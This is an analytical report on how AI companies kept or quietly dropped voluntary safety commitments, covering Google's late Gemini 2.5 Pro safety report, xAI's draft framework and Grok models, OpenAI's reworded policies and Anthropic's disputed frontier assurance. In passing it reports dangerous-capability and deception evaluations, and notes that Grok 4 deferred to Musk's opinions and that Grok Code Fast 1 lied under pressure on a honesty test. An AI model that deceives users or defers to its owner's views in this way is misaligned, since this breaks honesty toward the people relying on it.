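- On cyberattacks, it solved 6 of 8 easy, 11 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard challenges in one set of tests.
- On AI research, it reached an average normalised score of 0.73 on a public set of machine-learning tasks.
- On deception, it solved 2 of 5 challenges that required stealth and 2 of 11 that tested its awareness of its own situation.

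None of these results reached a critical level. The cyber tests did reach an alert threshold for one such level, which concerns how much a model helps human attackers, and Google concluded that its models might reach that level in the foreseeable future. In response, it planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. Anyone deciding in early April whether to rely on the model or worry about it would have wanted to know this.

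It is not clear when Google ran these tests. In the May edition, it said its evaluations of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. The same safety-buffer argument came up over GPT-4o, though in this case the developer had written the buffer down beforehand. But an assessment of 2.0 could not show that 2.5 would use up part of the buffer in cyberattacks. Either Google tested for that only after 25 March, and so released the model without knowing, or it tested earlier and left the finding out of its first report.

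In the April edition of the model card, Google wrote that its evaluations and red-teaming took place "prior to release", and it included the dangerous-capability tests in the list that followed. In the May edition, Google dropped those three words from the corresponding sentence and moved the dangerous-capability tests to their own section. The edit may be innocent, since the card now covered two versions of the model and Google had rewritten much of the passage. Still, the later card gives less support to the claim that all the testing came before release.

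The updated card also mentioned third-party testers without naming them. A longer technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in late June. According to the campaign group PauseAI, none of the documents Google published between April and June identified the outside testers or stated whether any government had taken part.

### The letter from 60 lawmakers

On 29 August 2025 PauseAI's British branch released an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 UK lawmakers. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a peer who campaigns on digital rights. The web page for PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. TIME and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) both date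 the Seoul summit to February 2024, but it took place in May, ten months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The letter's signatories accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, particularly the paragraph on involving outsiders. They rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to define deployment as the point at which the public gets access, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and state for each release which governments and independent bodies had tested the model and when. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that asks drivers to send feedback when the brakes fail.

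Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, "including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". A spokesperson said its models underwent rigorous checks by UK AISI and other third parties as part of the development process, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The company also gave TIME the names it had withheld since April, saying it had shared the model with UK AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. UK AISI, however, had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

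Without that last detail, a reader told that UK AISI had checked Gemini 2.5 as part of its development would probably assume that the checks came before the public could use it. Google could reply that an experimental model is still in development, and that UK AISI may well have had the model before the final version came out in June. That reply depends entirely on Google's own definition of a release, which is why the lawmakers' first demand was for a different definition.

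### Google's conduct against the Seoul wording

Critics have brought several complaints under the Seoul text, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The delay in publishing attracted the most attention, but it does not clearly contradict the wording of the commitments. Signatories affirmed that they would publicly report what their models can do and where they fail, and in paragraph VII they promised "public transparency" about how they assess risks. AGORA's copy of the text has no deadline for either. The White House commitment to report on significant new models, which Transformer and Nolan and Kahn also accused Google of breaking, has no deadline either. Gemini 2.5 Pro was surely significant, given what Google claimed for it, and the release was public. So Google was obliged to publish a report, and it did so late. This was a fairly serious shortfall, because people used the model for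 almost five weeks before they could read about its dangerous capabilities.

Under paragraph I, signatories must assess a model's risks before they deploy it, and they "should also consider" results from outside evaluators, their home governments and other bodies "as appropriate". Google says it tested the model before release, and nobody has shown otherwise. The words "as appropriate" let the company decide whether outside tests are appropriate at all. UK AISI was also not Google's home institute, because the text defines a company's home government by the location of its headquarters, and the signatory was Google, in California, rather than its division in London. Giving UK AISI the model late therefore did not breach paragraph I.

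PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accepts this, since it accuses Google of breaking only the spirit of paragraph I. The group has a good case for that charge. An institute that receives a model before release can find a danger in time for the developer to fix it or delay the release. If the institute finds the danger after release, someone may already have misused the model, though the finding can still help with the next one. TIME gives no dates for the tests by the three outside firms, so Google may have had some independent results by 25 March, but it could easily have said so if it had.

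The complaint about government involvement is the strongest. Under paragraph VIII, signatories must explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of their models. The words "if at all" allow a company to leave governments out, but it must then say so. Google did not disclose in its first model card whether governments were involved. According to PauseAI, it did not do so in the later documents either, and it gave no answer when Fortune asked directly. The reference to unnamed "third party external testers" does not show whether any worked for a government. The information was evidently not too sensitive to publish, because Google gave it to TIME in August.

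PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. On the most natural reading, Google was in breach of paragraph VIII until the end of August, when it told TIME who had received the model and that UK AISI had got it late. Two defences are possible, but neither is convincing. Google could argue that the paragraph sets no deadline, but it published several accounts of its testing between April and June and left out government involvement each time, so the omission looks deliberate rather than merely late. It could also argue that the paragraph refers to a company's models in general, so a single description of how it usually works with governments might be enough. That description would have misled readers about Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google had stopped following what was, as far as anyone knew, its usual practice of giving UK AISI its models early.

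The lawmakers' demands would have left little room for argument. If Google had agreed that public access counts as deployment, it could not have used the "experimental" label to postpone its report. If it had also published a timeline, a late report would have been a breach that anyone could verify. Requiring the report on launch day might lead a company to rush its tests, as OpenAI's staff had to, or take people off safety work to finish the paperwork. A fixed deadline a few weeks after launch would avoid this, so long as the developer finished the tests before release and announced any serious finding immediately.

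### Access after the dispute

During Britain's 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, said he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, according to TIME, the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation to align more closely with the Trump administration. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told the magazine that his group had singled out Google because DeepMind was nearby. He said other companies had apparently broken their pledges too, and he wanted regulation to replace such promises.

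Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that, as of September 2025, no rulebook yet required developers to share their models for evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that Politico had found withholding their models in 2024, were by then building closer relationships with the testing institutes. Google DeepMind, the exception in Politico's report, now faced complaints from civil society groups that its new way of releasing models let it avoid its commitments.

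## Safety documents that came late or not at all

The Seoul commitments gave Google no deadline for reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they set a single deadline for all signatories to publish their safety frameworks. AGORA's copy gives it as "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the end of the Seoul summit, says that developers will publish "ahead of" the Paris summit. A company that published on the opening day would meet the first wording but not the second. Otherwise the deadline leaves little room for dispute, and checking whether a developer met it doesn't require the developer's cooperation.

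### Who published by the Paris summit

METR's running list of frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included eleven companies soon after the summit. At most eleven of the twenty signatories therefore met the deadline, and one of the eleven, xAI, had published only a draft. Nvidia had brought the total to twelve by the time METR surveyed the frameworks in March 2025. METR's December 2025 survey covers the same twelve companies, so no other signatory had published a framework in the intervening nine months.

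| Status on METR's lists | Original sixteen signatories | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published by soon after the summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | Magic |
| Published by March 2025 | None | Nvidia |
| Published a related document that METR does not count | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing by December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

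The duty to publish a framework applies to all six companies in the bottom row, whether or not they have built a frontier model. Some of them could say that they had no such model and that the Seoul text covers "frontier AI models or systems only". But the text calls for each organisation to demonstrate its practices by publishing, and a company without a frontier model could have written a short document about what it would do if it built one. The four original signatories are therefore in breach. 01.AI and MiniMax have a better excuse for not publishing by February, because the British government added them to the list only three days before the summit, but that hardly explains why they still had not published a framework in December.

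IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. According to METR, IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Seoul text calls for a framework "focused on severe risks", so IBM's summary does not satisfy the wording. Whether Samsung's framework does depends on how much it covers beyond ordinary product safety.

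At least one of the companies that missed the deadline still had no published framework in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, has outside experts grade AI companies for its *AI Safety Index*. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, had not published a framework, and recommended that Mistral publish "a full safety framework". It describes Z.ai as deferring entirely to government guidance and says that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier models. These judgements suggest why the two companies may not have made a framework a priority, but neither company has offered them as a reason for missing the deadline.

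### What the frameworks contained

A document published on time could still fall short of the Seoul commitments, under which signatories had to set thresholds, explain how they chose them, and say how outsiders take part.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment, and it gave six of them an F. The best grade was a B-, for Anthropic. The ten presumably include the six original signatories without a full framework, which would mean that four others, including Meta and xAI, had published something and still fell short. The Midas Project also found that risk thresholds were vague across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The letter grades are one campaigning group's opinion, but METR's more neutral surveys broadly support them.

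In March 2025 METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks; Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had none. Only seven frameworks had conditions for halting the development of a model, although every signatory had accepted at Seoul that it might have to halt development. By December, eight frameworks had such conditions. A framework without capability thresholds does not automatically break the commitment, since the Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds by estimates of risk or by how people will use the model. But the company or outsiders must be able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold.

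Some developers also heavily qualified the promises in their frameworks, with exceptions that the Seoul text does not contain. Google's February 2025 version said that Google's adoption of its protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones, and Meta promised security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve documents, with a median of about 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score only 54 per cent. The scores are low partly because the scale is demanding, but the paper also found that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether companies had kept them.

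### xAI's draft and its own deadline

On 10 February 2025 xAI (2025) published a *Risk Management Framework* marked "DRAFT" across its pages. It named tests that xAI might use but left the thresholds blank. The threshold for a test of practical virology, for example, was "X% (e.g. 15%)". The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development". It may not have covered Grok 4, released that July, if xAI had already begun work on that model.

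Nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold of X per cent, so the draft met the Seoul deadline but not the requirement to set thresholds. xAI more or less acknowledged this by writing that it planned to release an updated version "within three months". It repeated the sentence in a second draft on 20 February. The update was due on 10 May under the first draft and 20 May under the second.

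xAI missed both dates. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still advised xAI to improve its "current draft". xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, three months after the later date and six months after the Seoul deadline. It does not appear to have publicly explained the delay.

Under the wording of the Seoul text, xAI was in breach from February to August. It had already promised the governments at Seoul a framework with thresholds, and its three-month plan was a proposal to finish that framework late. It then missed its own May deadline, so it deserves no credit for the plan. xAI's best defence is that it wrote "we plan to", which is weaker than a promise. That would be a good defence if xAI had volunteered the document, but the Seoul commitment already required it.

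In the August version, xAI finally set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model tells the truth under pressure. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic dangers it was meant to cover.

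xAI exceeded the second limit almost immediately. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article drawing on The Midas Project's tracking of company policies, xAI released a programming model called Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a MASK score of 71.9 per cent. xAI did give a reason this time. In a passage quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, it said that the model was for coding and that it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result was not a serious concern. The rule has no exception for coding models. xAI could point to the words "may utilize" in the framework's introduction, but on that reading the framework never committed it to anything.

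### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, between the missed date and the final framework, and published no safety report with it. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether a report existed or was coming and got no reply. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, denied on X that the company had done no safety testing. He said that it had run "dangerous capability evals" but did not give the results.

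Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". He said outsiders could not tell which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, or whether the results called for more safeguards. He also pointed out that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own on political subjects. xAI confirmed this after the release and changed the model's instructions. Preparing a safety report might not have revealed the problem, but developers are supposed to use these reports to tell users about unexpected behaviour of this kind.

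xAI's duty to report on Grok 4 came only from Seoul and had no deadline. xAI's own framework was weaker still, since both the draft and the final version say only that the company "may publish" test results when it releases a major model. Its first safety report, for Grok 4, appeared along with the framework in August. Grok 4 therefore had a report in the end, and the case is a shortfall, though a worse one than Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had at least told reporters that a report was coming.

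xAI has become more definite since then. It replaced its framework on 30 December 2025 with a version from xAI written to comply with SB 53, and xAI's current edition took effect on 30 June 2026. On its website, xAI's *Trust & Safety* page now says that the company publishes detailed model cards for "each of our frontier models".

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

That wording lets a company decide which of its models are frontier models. OpenAI had already relied on the distinction in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1, a model aimed mainly at software developers, without a safety report. Unlike xAI, OpenAI gave a reason, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a report of its own.

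Whether this was a good reason under the White House commitments depends on what "current" means in the phrase "the current industry frontier". If it means July 2023, GPT-4.1 should be compared with GPT-4, which was two years older, and OpenAI almost certainly had to publish a report. If it means the time of each release, GPT-4.1 should be compared with the best models of April 2025. OpenAI had by then released o1 and o3-mini, which were stronger at step-by-step reasoning, so it probably did not have to publish one.

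The text names specific models as examples, which suggests a fixed standard. But technology improves so quickly that a fixed standard would soon cover almost every model a large developer released, including small, cheap ones, and the companies probably did not intend that. A moving standard seems the more natural reading, which makes OpenAI's omission defensible but not clearly right.

OpenAI's case for exempting GPT-4.1 looks stronger under the Seoul commitments. Their definition of a frontier model is somewhat broader, because a model only has to equal the best, but GPT-4.1 probably did not meet it overall. However, overall ability is a poor guide to particular dangers. A model that trails the leaders at mathematics may still be among the best at writing code, and therefore at helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI may well have checked for this, but without a report, its customers had to take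 the company's word that GPT-4.1 was exempt.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think

A similar dispute arose in 2026, this time over whether Google had released a new model. On 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

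The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any safety documents for the Deep Think update. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further testing by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that users "appear to have had access" to it for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

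The inference is plausible, but the timing does not prove it. Neither does the jump in the score, because a mode that reasons for longer can score much higher with the same underlying model. If Google ran the further tests before 12 February, it also met its duty to evaluate, and the complaint is only that it did not publish them. Google's first answer is still hard to accept, because its framework ties new tests to an increase in performance, and the score had more than doubled, whichever underlying model Google used.

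### Calendar dates and release dates

A critic could show that xAI missed its May deadline by checking the date in the draft. It is harder to show that OpenAI owed a report on GPT-4.1, because a critic has to establish where the frontier was in April 2025, and OpenAI, which decides whether to publish, also has the best information about that. A stricter definition of "release" would not help, because nobody disputes that OpenAI released GPT-4.1. It would not have helped with Deep Think either, where the dispute was over which model Google had offered under a familiar name. The definition that the lawmakers asked Google to adopt would have ruled out only the "experimental" excuse.

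A duty to publish safety documents with each release is more useful to the public than a one-time deadline like Seoul's, because it applies to every new model and produces the information when people need it. xAI could meet the Seoul deadline with a document that left its thresholds blank, and the text sets no later date for companies that missed it.

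## Pledges removed or reworded without notice

xAI's missed deadline stood in a dated document, but many other promises appear only on web pages, which a company can change in minutes without telling anyone. If nobody has saved the old version, critics cannot prove what the company promised.

### How outsiders find the changes

Most comparisons of old and new wording start with an archived copy. The Wayback Machine, a public archive, saves copies of web pages on different dates, so a reader can compare two copies to see which words were removed. GigaLaw's *Google Drops Pledge Against Using AI for Weapons Development, Surveillance* cites such a copy for a list of uses of AI that Google had promised to avoid.

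Saved copies also narrow down the date of a change. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reported that weapons and surveillance were still on Google's list on 30 January 2025, five days before the company published its new principles. Five days is precise enough for most purposes, but if the nearest copies are months apart, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company withdrew a pledge before acting against it or broke it while it was still in force.

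Journalists also use screenshots. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) relied on them for Google's old text. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* reproduces OpenAI's usage policy from before and after an edit in January 2024. Screenshots are easier to fake than copies in a public archive, but this matters little when the company confirms the change, as OpenAI did.

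Someone still has to look for unannounced changes. The Midas Project runs a public dashboard called Watchtower, which, according to Gallagher, tracks changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Commercial services do similar work. ConductAtlas' page *Preparedness Framework (Updated April 15, 2025)* offers same-day alerts and reports 27 documented changes by OpenAI in 30 days. Most were presumably minor, but few readers would find an important one among them by hand.

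Software that compares two versions of a document works well when a company only deletes a sentence. When a company rewrites the whole document, the software marks nearly every line as new. Someone then has to search the new version for each old promise, which is easier for people who already know the document well.

### What changed, and what the companies announced

The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) appeared two days after OpenAI removed the ban. The table compares that change with three later ones.

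| Document and date | Old wording | New wording | Who drew attention to it | What the company announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policy, 10 January 2024 | Bans on "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | A ban on using the service to "harm yourself or others", with weapons as an example | The Intercept | A more readable policy |
| Google's AI principles, 4 February 2025 | A list of applications "we will not pursue", including weapons and some surveillance | A promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" | Love and colleagues, among others | New principles, without mention of the dropped promises |
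| Anthropic's Transparency Hub, by early March 2025 | A list that included the White House commitments | The page without those commitments | The Midas Project | Nothing, as far as is known |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 15 April 2025 | Tests on versions fine-tuned for misuse | Fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do "if the weights will be released" | Steven Adler | A new version with twelve listed changes, none about these tests |

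OpenAI told the public that it had rewritten its usage policy. Its notice, quoted by Army Technology, said the company had made the policies "more readable" and "added service-specific guidance". Readers would have had little reason to suspect from this that OpenAI had deleted a ban on military use. Palazzolo writes in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change mostly went unnoticed until The Intercept's article.

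Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, first told The Intercept that the company wanted broad principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others". In a later email, he said OpenAI also wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the new policy would provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions". The second reason explains the edit much better than the first, since "military and warfare" was already short and clear. Helping to defend computer networks may be a good reason to relax a blanket ban, but OpenAI could have said so in its original notice.

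Felix also declined to say whether the new ban on harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the wording could let OpenAI support military operations as long as its product was not directly involved in developing weapons.

Google published a blog post on the day it changed its principles, and a spokesperson referred reporters to it. Data Center Dynamics described the post as a defence of the decision to drop the pledge. AFP's report, printed in The Star as *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025), noted that the post did not mention the old promises. Google argued in the post that "democracies should lead in AI development", which is a reason for a company to work with governments on defence, but a reader who had never seen the earlier list would not have learned that Google had removed it.

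The old pledge, which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in 2018, was narrower than many headlines suggested. It excluded weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google could have sold ordinary office software to an army without breaking the pledge, but it did rule out some products completely. The replacement text, which the Jersey Evening Post (2025) set beside the old one, describes how Google will supervise its work, which would not by itself rule out a weapons project.

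OpenAI gave far more notice of its April 2025 revision. It published a numbered version, an explanation and a list of "key changes". In the list, it openly disclosed some reductions, such as moving persuasion out of the framework and giving less priority to safety drills. But in the item closest to the tests of fine-tuned models, OpenAI wrote only that it was providing "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities, and it did not mention the tests in its announcement either. Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who noticed the omission, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he told his followers that he was "overall happy" about the update, as Fortune reported.

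Adler was right that the old promise was gone, but OpenAI had narrowed these tests, not abolished them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers must use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, and they should match their methods to the access that outsiders will have. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, for example, testers should try fine-tuning it, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. For a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, a version that does not refuse may be enough. Removing refusals reveals the knowledge already in a model, while fine-tuning can also add new knowledge, for example about virology.

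The revised framework also has a separate rule for when OpenAI itself fine-tunes a model it has already found to be below the "High" threshold. The resulting model will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe it has become significantly more capable. When CyberScoop asked OpenAI to clarify its policies, a spokesperson pointed to passages in the new framework that set out the current rules, but OpenAI had still left the old promise off its list of changes.

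OpenAI's mission statement in its tax filings has reportedly also lost the word "safely". The edit may reflect the company's priorities, but it is a weaker case than the other four because a mission statement sets a goal and does not promise any particular test or report. The April 2025 framework also omits the word when it gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", but in the next sentence OpenAI writes that it is "committed to safely developing and deploying" its systems.

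### Deleting a page, ending a commitment and changing conduct

Anthropic's edit is a good reason not to assume that a company that deletes the text of a promise has dropped the promise or started to behave differently. Reports of these edits often treat the deletion as proof of the first, or even the second.

In early March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that the White House commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a page the company had set up to track its voluntary pledges. The missing items included promises to share information on managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) quotes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote, "This isn't a change in substance", and said the company was working on a fix and still followed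 the commitments.

Anthropic's edit was a failure of record-keeping, not a breach or withdrawal of its commitments. The page only recorded promises Anthropic had made to the White House, so deleting the list did not end them, and Clark made clear that Anthropic did not intend it to. The Midas Project's posts, as reported, did not point to any change in the company's behaviour either. Clark's assurance does not prove that Anthropic was keeping all eight commitments, but that was just as uncertain before the edit.

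Google and OpenAI went further by withdrawing promises they had made in their own policies. The edits do not establish that either company changed what it did. Google may have had no weapons project before or after 4 February 2025. At OpenAI, some military use may have come before the edit. The Intercept found custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform that suggested US military personnel were already using the technology for paperwork. It had also reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce its ban.

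Anthropic openly ended a commitment in February 2026 when, as Gallagher recounts, it published a new version of its safety framework without its earlier pledge to pause development.

A developer can also depart from a promise without changing its wording, and comparing versions of the text will not reveal this. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. For that rating, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment". According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also carry out long tasks without human direction.

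OpenAI's framework gives this argument some support, since its description of the cybersecurity risk mentions such autonomy. But the list of required safeguards beside it does not include autonomy as a condition. Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the language was not ambiguous, and theirs is the more natural reading. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by amending the framework before the release and explaining the change.

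### What adequate notice would look like

A company that wants readers to know about a change has to keep the old version available with an accurate date, mark what it removed as well as what it added, and explain why it made the change. If it removes a promise, it should say whether the commitment has ended or moved to another document. If Anthropic had said this in one sentence in March 2025, it would have prevented the dispute. Google only had to add to its blog post that it was dropping the 2018 list.

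A date on a page is useful only if the company updates it with every edit. One archived copy of the Transparency Hub, from Anthropic (2024), lists the White House commitments fourth among eight sets of pledges. It is dated 19 November 2024 but mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project that the company launched in February 2025, so someone must have edited the page after the printed date. Readers cannot tell from that date whether the copy shows the page before the commitments disappeared or after Anthropic put them back.

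Anthropic has since made its record easier to follow. A copy from Anthropic (2025) is dated 28 August 2025, and the page from Anthropic (2026), last updated on 23 July, links to archived versions for each of the three preceding half-years. The archive does not mark changes, so readers have to compare the versions themselves. With one copy every six months, it could also miss a pledge that was removed in March and restored in April.

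OpenAI's April 2025 revision came closest to meeting the whole standard. It had a date, a version number and a change log, and OpenAI gave reasons for several of the reductions, such as that persuasion risks did not fit its new definition of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to publicly acknowledge any decision to lower its safeguards because a competitor had released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI could answer Adler that it introduced the log with the words "key changes include" and so never claimed the log was complete. That is a fair reading, but a change log is of little use to outsiders if the company can leave out a safety test it no longer promises to run.

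So none of the three companies behind these edits showed all the elements of good notice in the documents at issue. SB 53's duty to explain changes applies to safety frameworks. Outsiders still depend on the company's goodwill, or on someone having saved a copy, to learn of changes to usage policies and to web pages that list old pledges.

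## Anthropic's disputed and withdrawn assurances

Some of Anthropic's early supporters believe they heard the company promise, in conversation, not to advance the frontier of AI capability. No published document contains that promise, so it can't be checked against archived pages. The dispute over Anthropic's edit to its Transparency Hub was easy to resolve because the White House text still existed.

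Anthropic made two later promises in writing, in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in September 2023. It promised to define its next safety level before it needed it, and to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It has since dropped both promises, the first with little notice and the second with a public announcement.

### The frontier assurance

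An AI developer advances the frontier when it releases a model more capable than any other. Many people who worry about AI think such releases are dangerous because they push competitors to hurry. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic with an emphasis on safety, and some of its funders and employees expected it not to advance the frontier.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). In it, the company wrote that it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". That statement does not mention releasing models. But Anthropic also wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude only once the gap between it and the best public models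 was smaller. A reader could reasonably have expected the company to keep delaying releases in this way, though the essay does not promise it.

Other parts of the essay support the opposite view. Anthropic argued that safety researchers need frontier models, because the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. It also described its research plans as short-term bets that it was ready to change.

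The private evidence is stronger but harder to check. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, wrote that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given him the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". His post is no longer online, but several people quoted it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen then described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. As Branwen understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, release only second-best ones, and wait for a competitor to go first. Another early investor, the former FTX cryptocurrency exchange executive Nishad Singh, reportedly had the same impression, but that claim comes second-hand from a critic of Anthropic.

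The dispute began in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3, which UK AISI had no time to test first. Anthropic said the largest version, Opus, was "leading the frontier of general intelligence" and beat its peers on most of the common benchmarks. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, users objected that Anthropic had either abandoned its position or exaggerated in its marketing.

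It was unclear whether Claude 3 had advanced the frontier. On all but one benchmark, Anthropic had compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. A newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, did better than Opus on every benchmark for which both had scores, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that others had reported higher scores for GPT-4 Turbo. One user tested both models on 267 word puzzles, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3. But Opus seemed to lead on a set of graduate-level science questions, and some users found it better at programming than its scores suggested. If Anthropic had promised only not to advance the frontier "meaningfully", it may have kept that promise with Claude 3. Later that year, however, a forum user reported asking Anthropic and being told that the company had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it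 believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art.

That reported answer is the closest thing to an official position in the dispute. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that even before he joined he had never understood the company to be ruling out advances. He said the early strategy was to think carefully about when to release models, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy had since replaced it with explicit rules. Other employees reportedly told a critic at a social event that holding back had been a de facto priority a couple of years earlier but never a commitment.

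People have understood the assurance in at least four ways:

- **A binding promise.** Moskovitz's word was "commitment", and he and Branwen independently reported similar things. Neither has published a written version, though, and someone who hears a strategy described with conviction can easily remember it as a promise.
- **An intention.** This fits the phrase "we do not wish" and the employees' recollections. Like the person who plans to go to the gym on Tuesday, Anthropic could then change its mind without breaking its word.
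- **A policy of not releasing first.** This fits Branwen's account and the delay of the first Claude. It is even compatible with a leaked pitch to investors, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up, since a company can train the best model and not release it. But investors would have had little reason to put billions into a company that was committed to selling the second-best product.
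- **A misunderstanding.** Supporters wanted one company to behave responsibly and may have heard what they hoped to hear. It would be odd, though, for several people to make the same mistake about private conversations with the same man.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic intended in 2022 to let others release first, that Amodei told people so, and that the plan lapsed as competition grew after ChatGPT launched that November. This accounts for the delayed release, the recollections of Moskovitz and Branwen, and the employees' description of an old priority. If it is right, Anthropic broke no promise, but people who had relied on its plans learned of the change from a product announcement.

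Documents from the period could prove this wrong. If Anthropic put a limit on releases in its agreements with early investors, the assurance was a binding promise. An internal release policy from 2022 would show that it was a rule the company had set itself, and notes or emails from the conversations might show whether Amodei qualified what he said. If Moskovitz's conversation took place after September 2023, Amodei gave an assurance that went well beyond the company's new written policy, which limited development only if safeguards failed to keep up. Until such evidence appears, the charge of a broken promise is an allegation.

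### The missing definition of ASL-4

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they were and required stronger safeguards at each level. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could, for example, substantially help someone obtain biological or chemical weapons.

Anthropic had not yet defined the levels above ASL-3, so it promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In a stricter passage, it committed to defining the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model. The order matters because a company that already has a powerful model, and customers waiting for it, will be tempted to set the next limit just above what that model can do.

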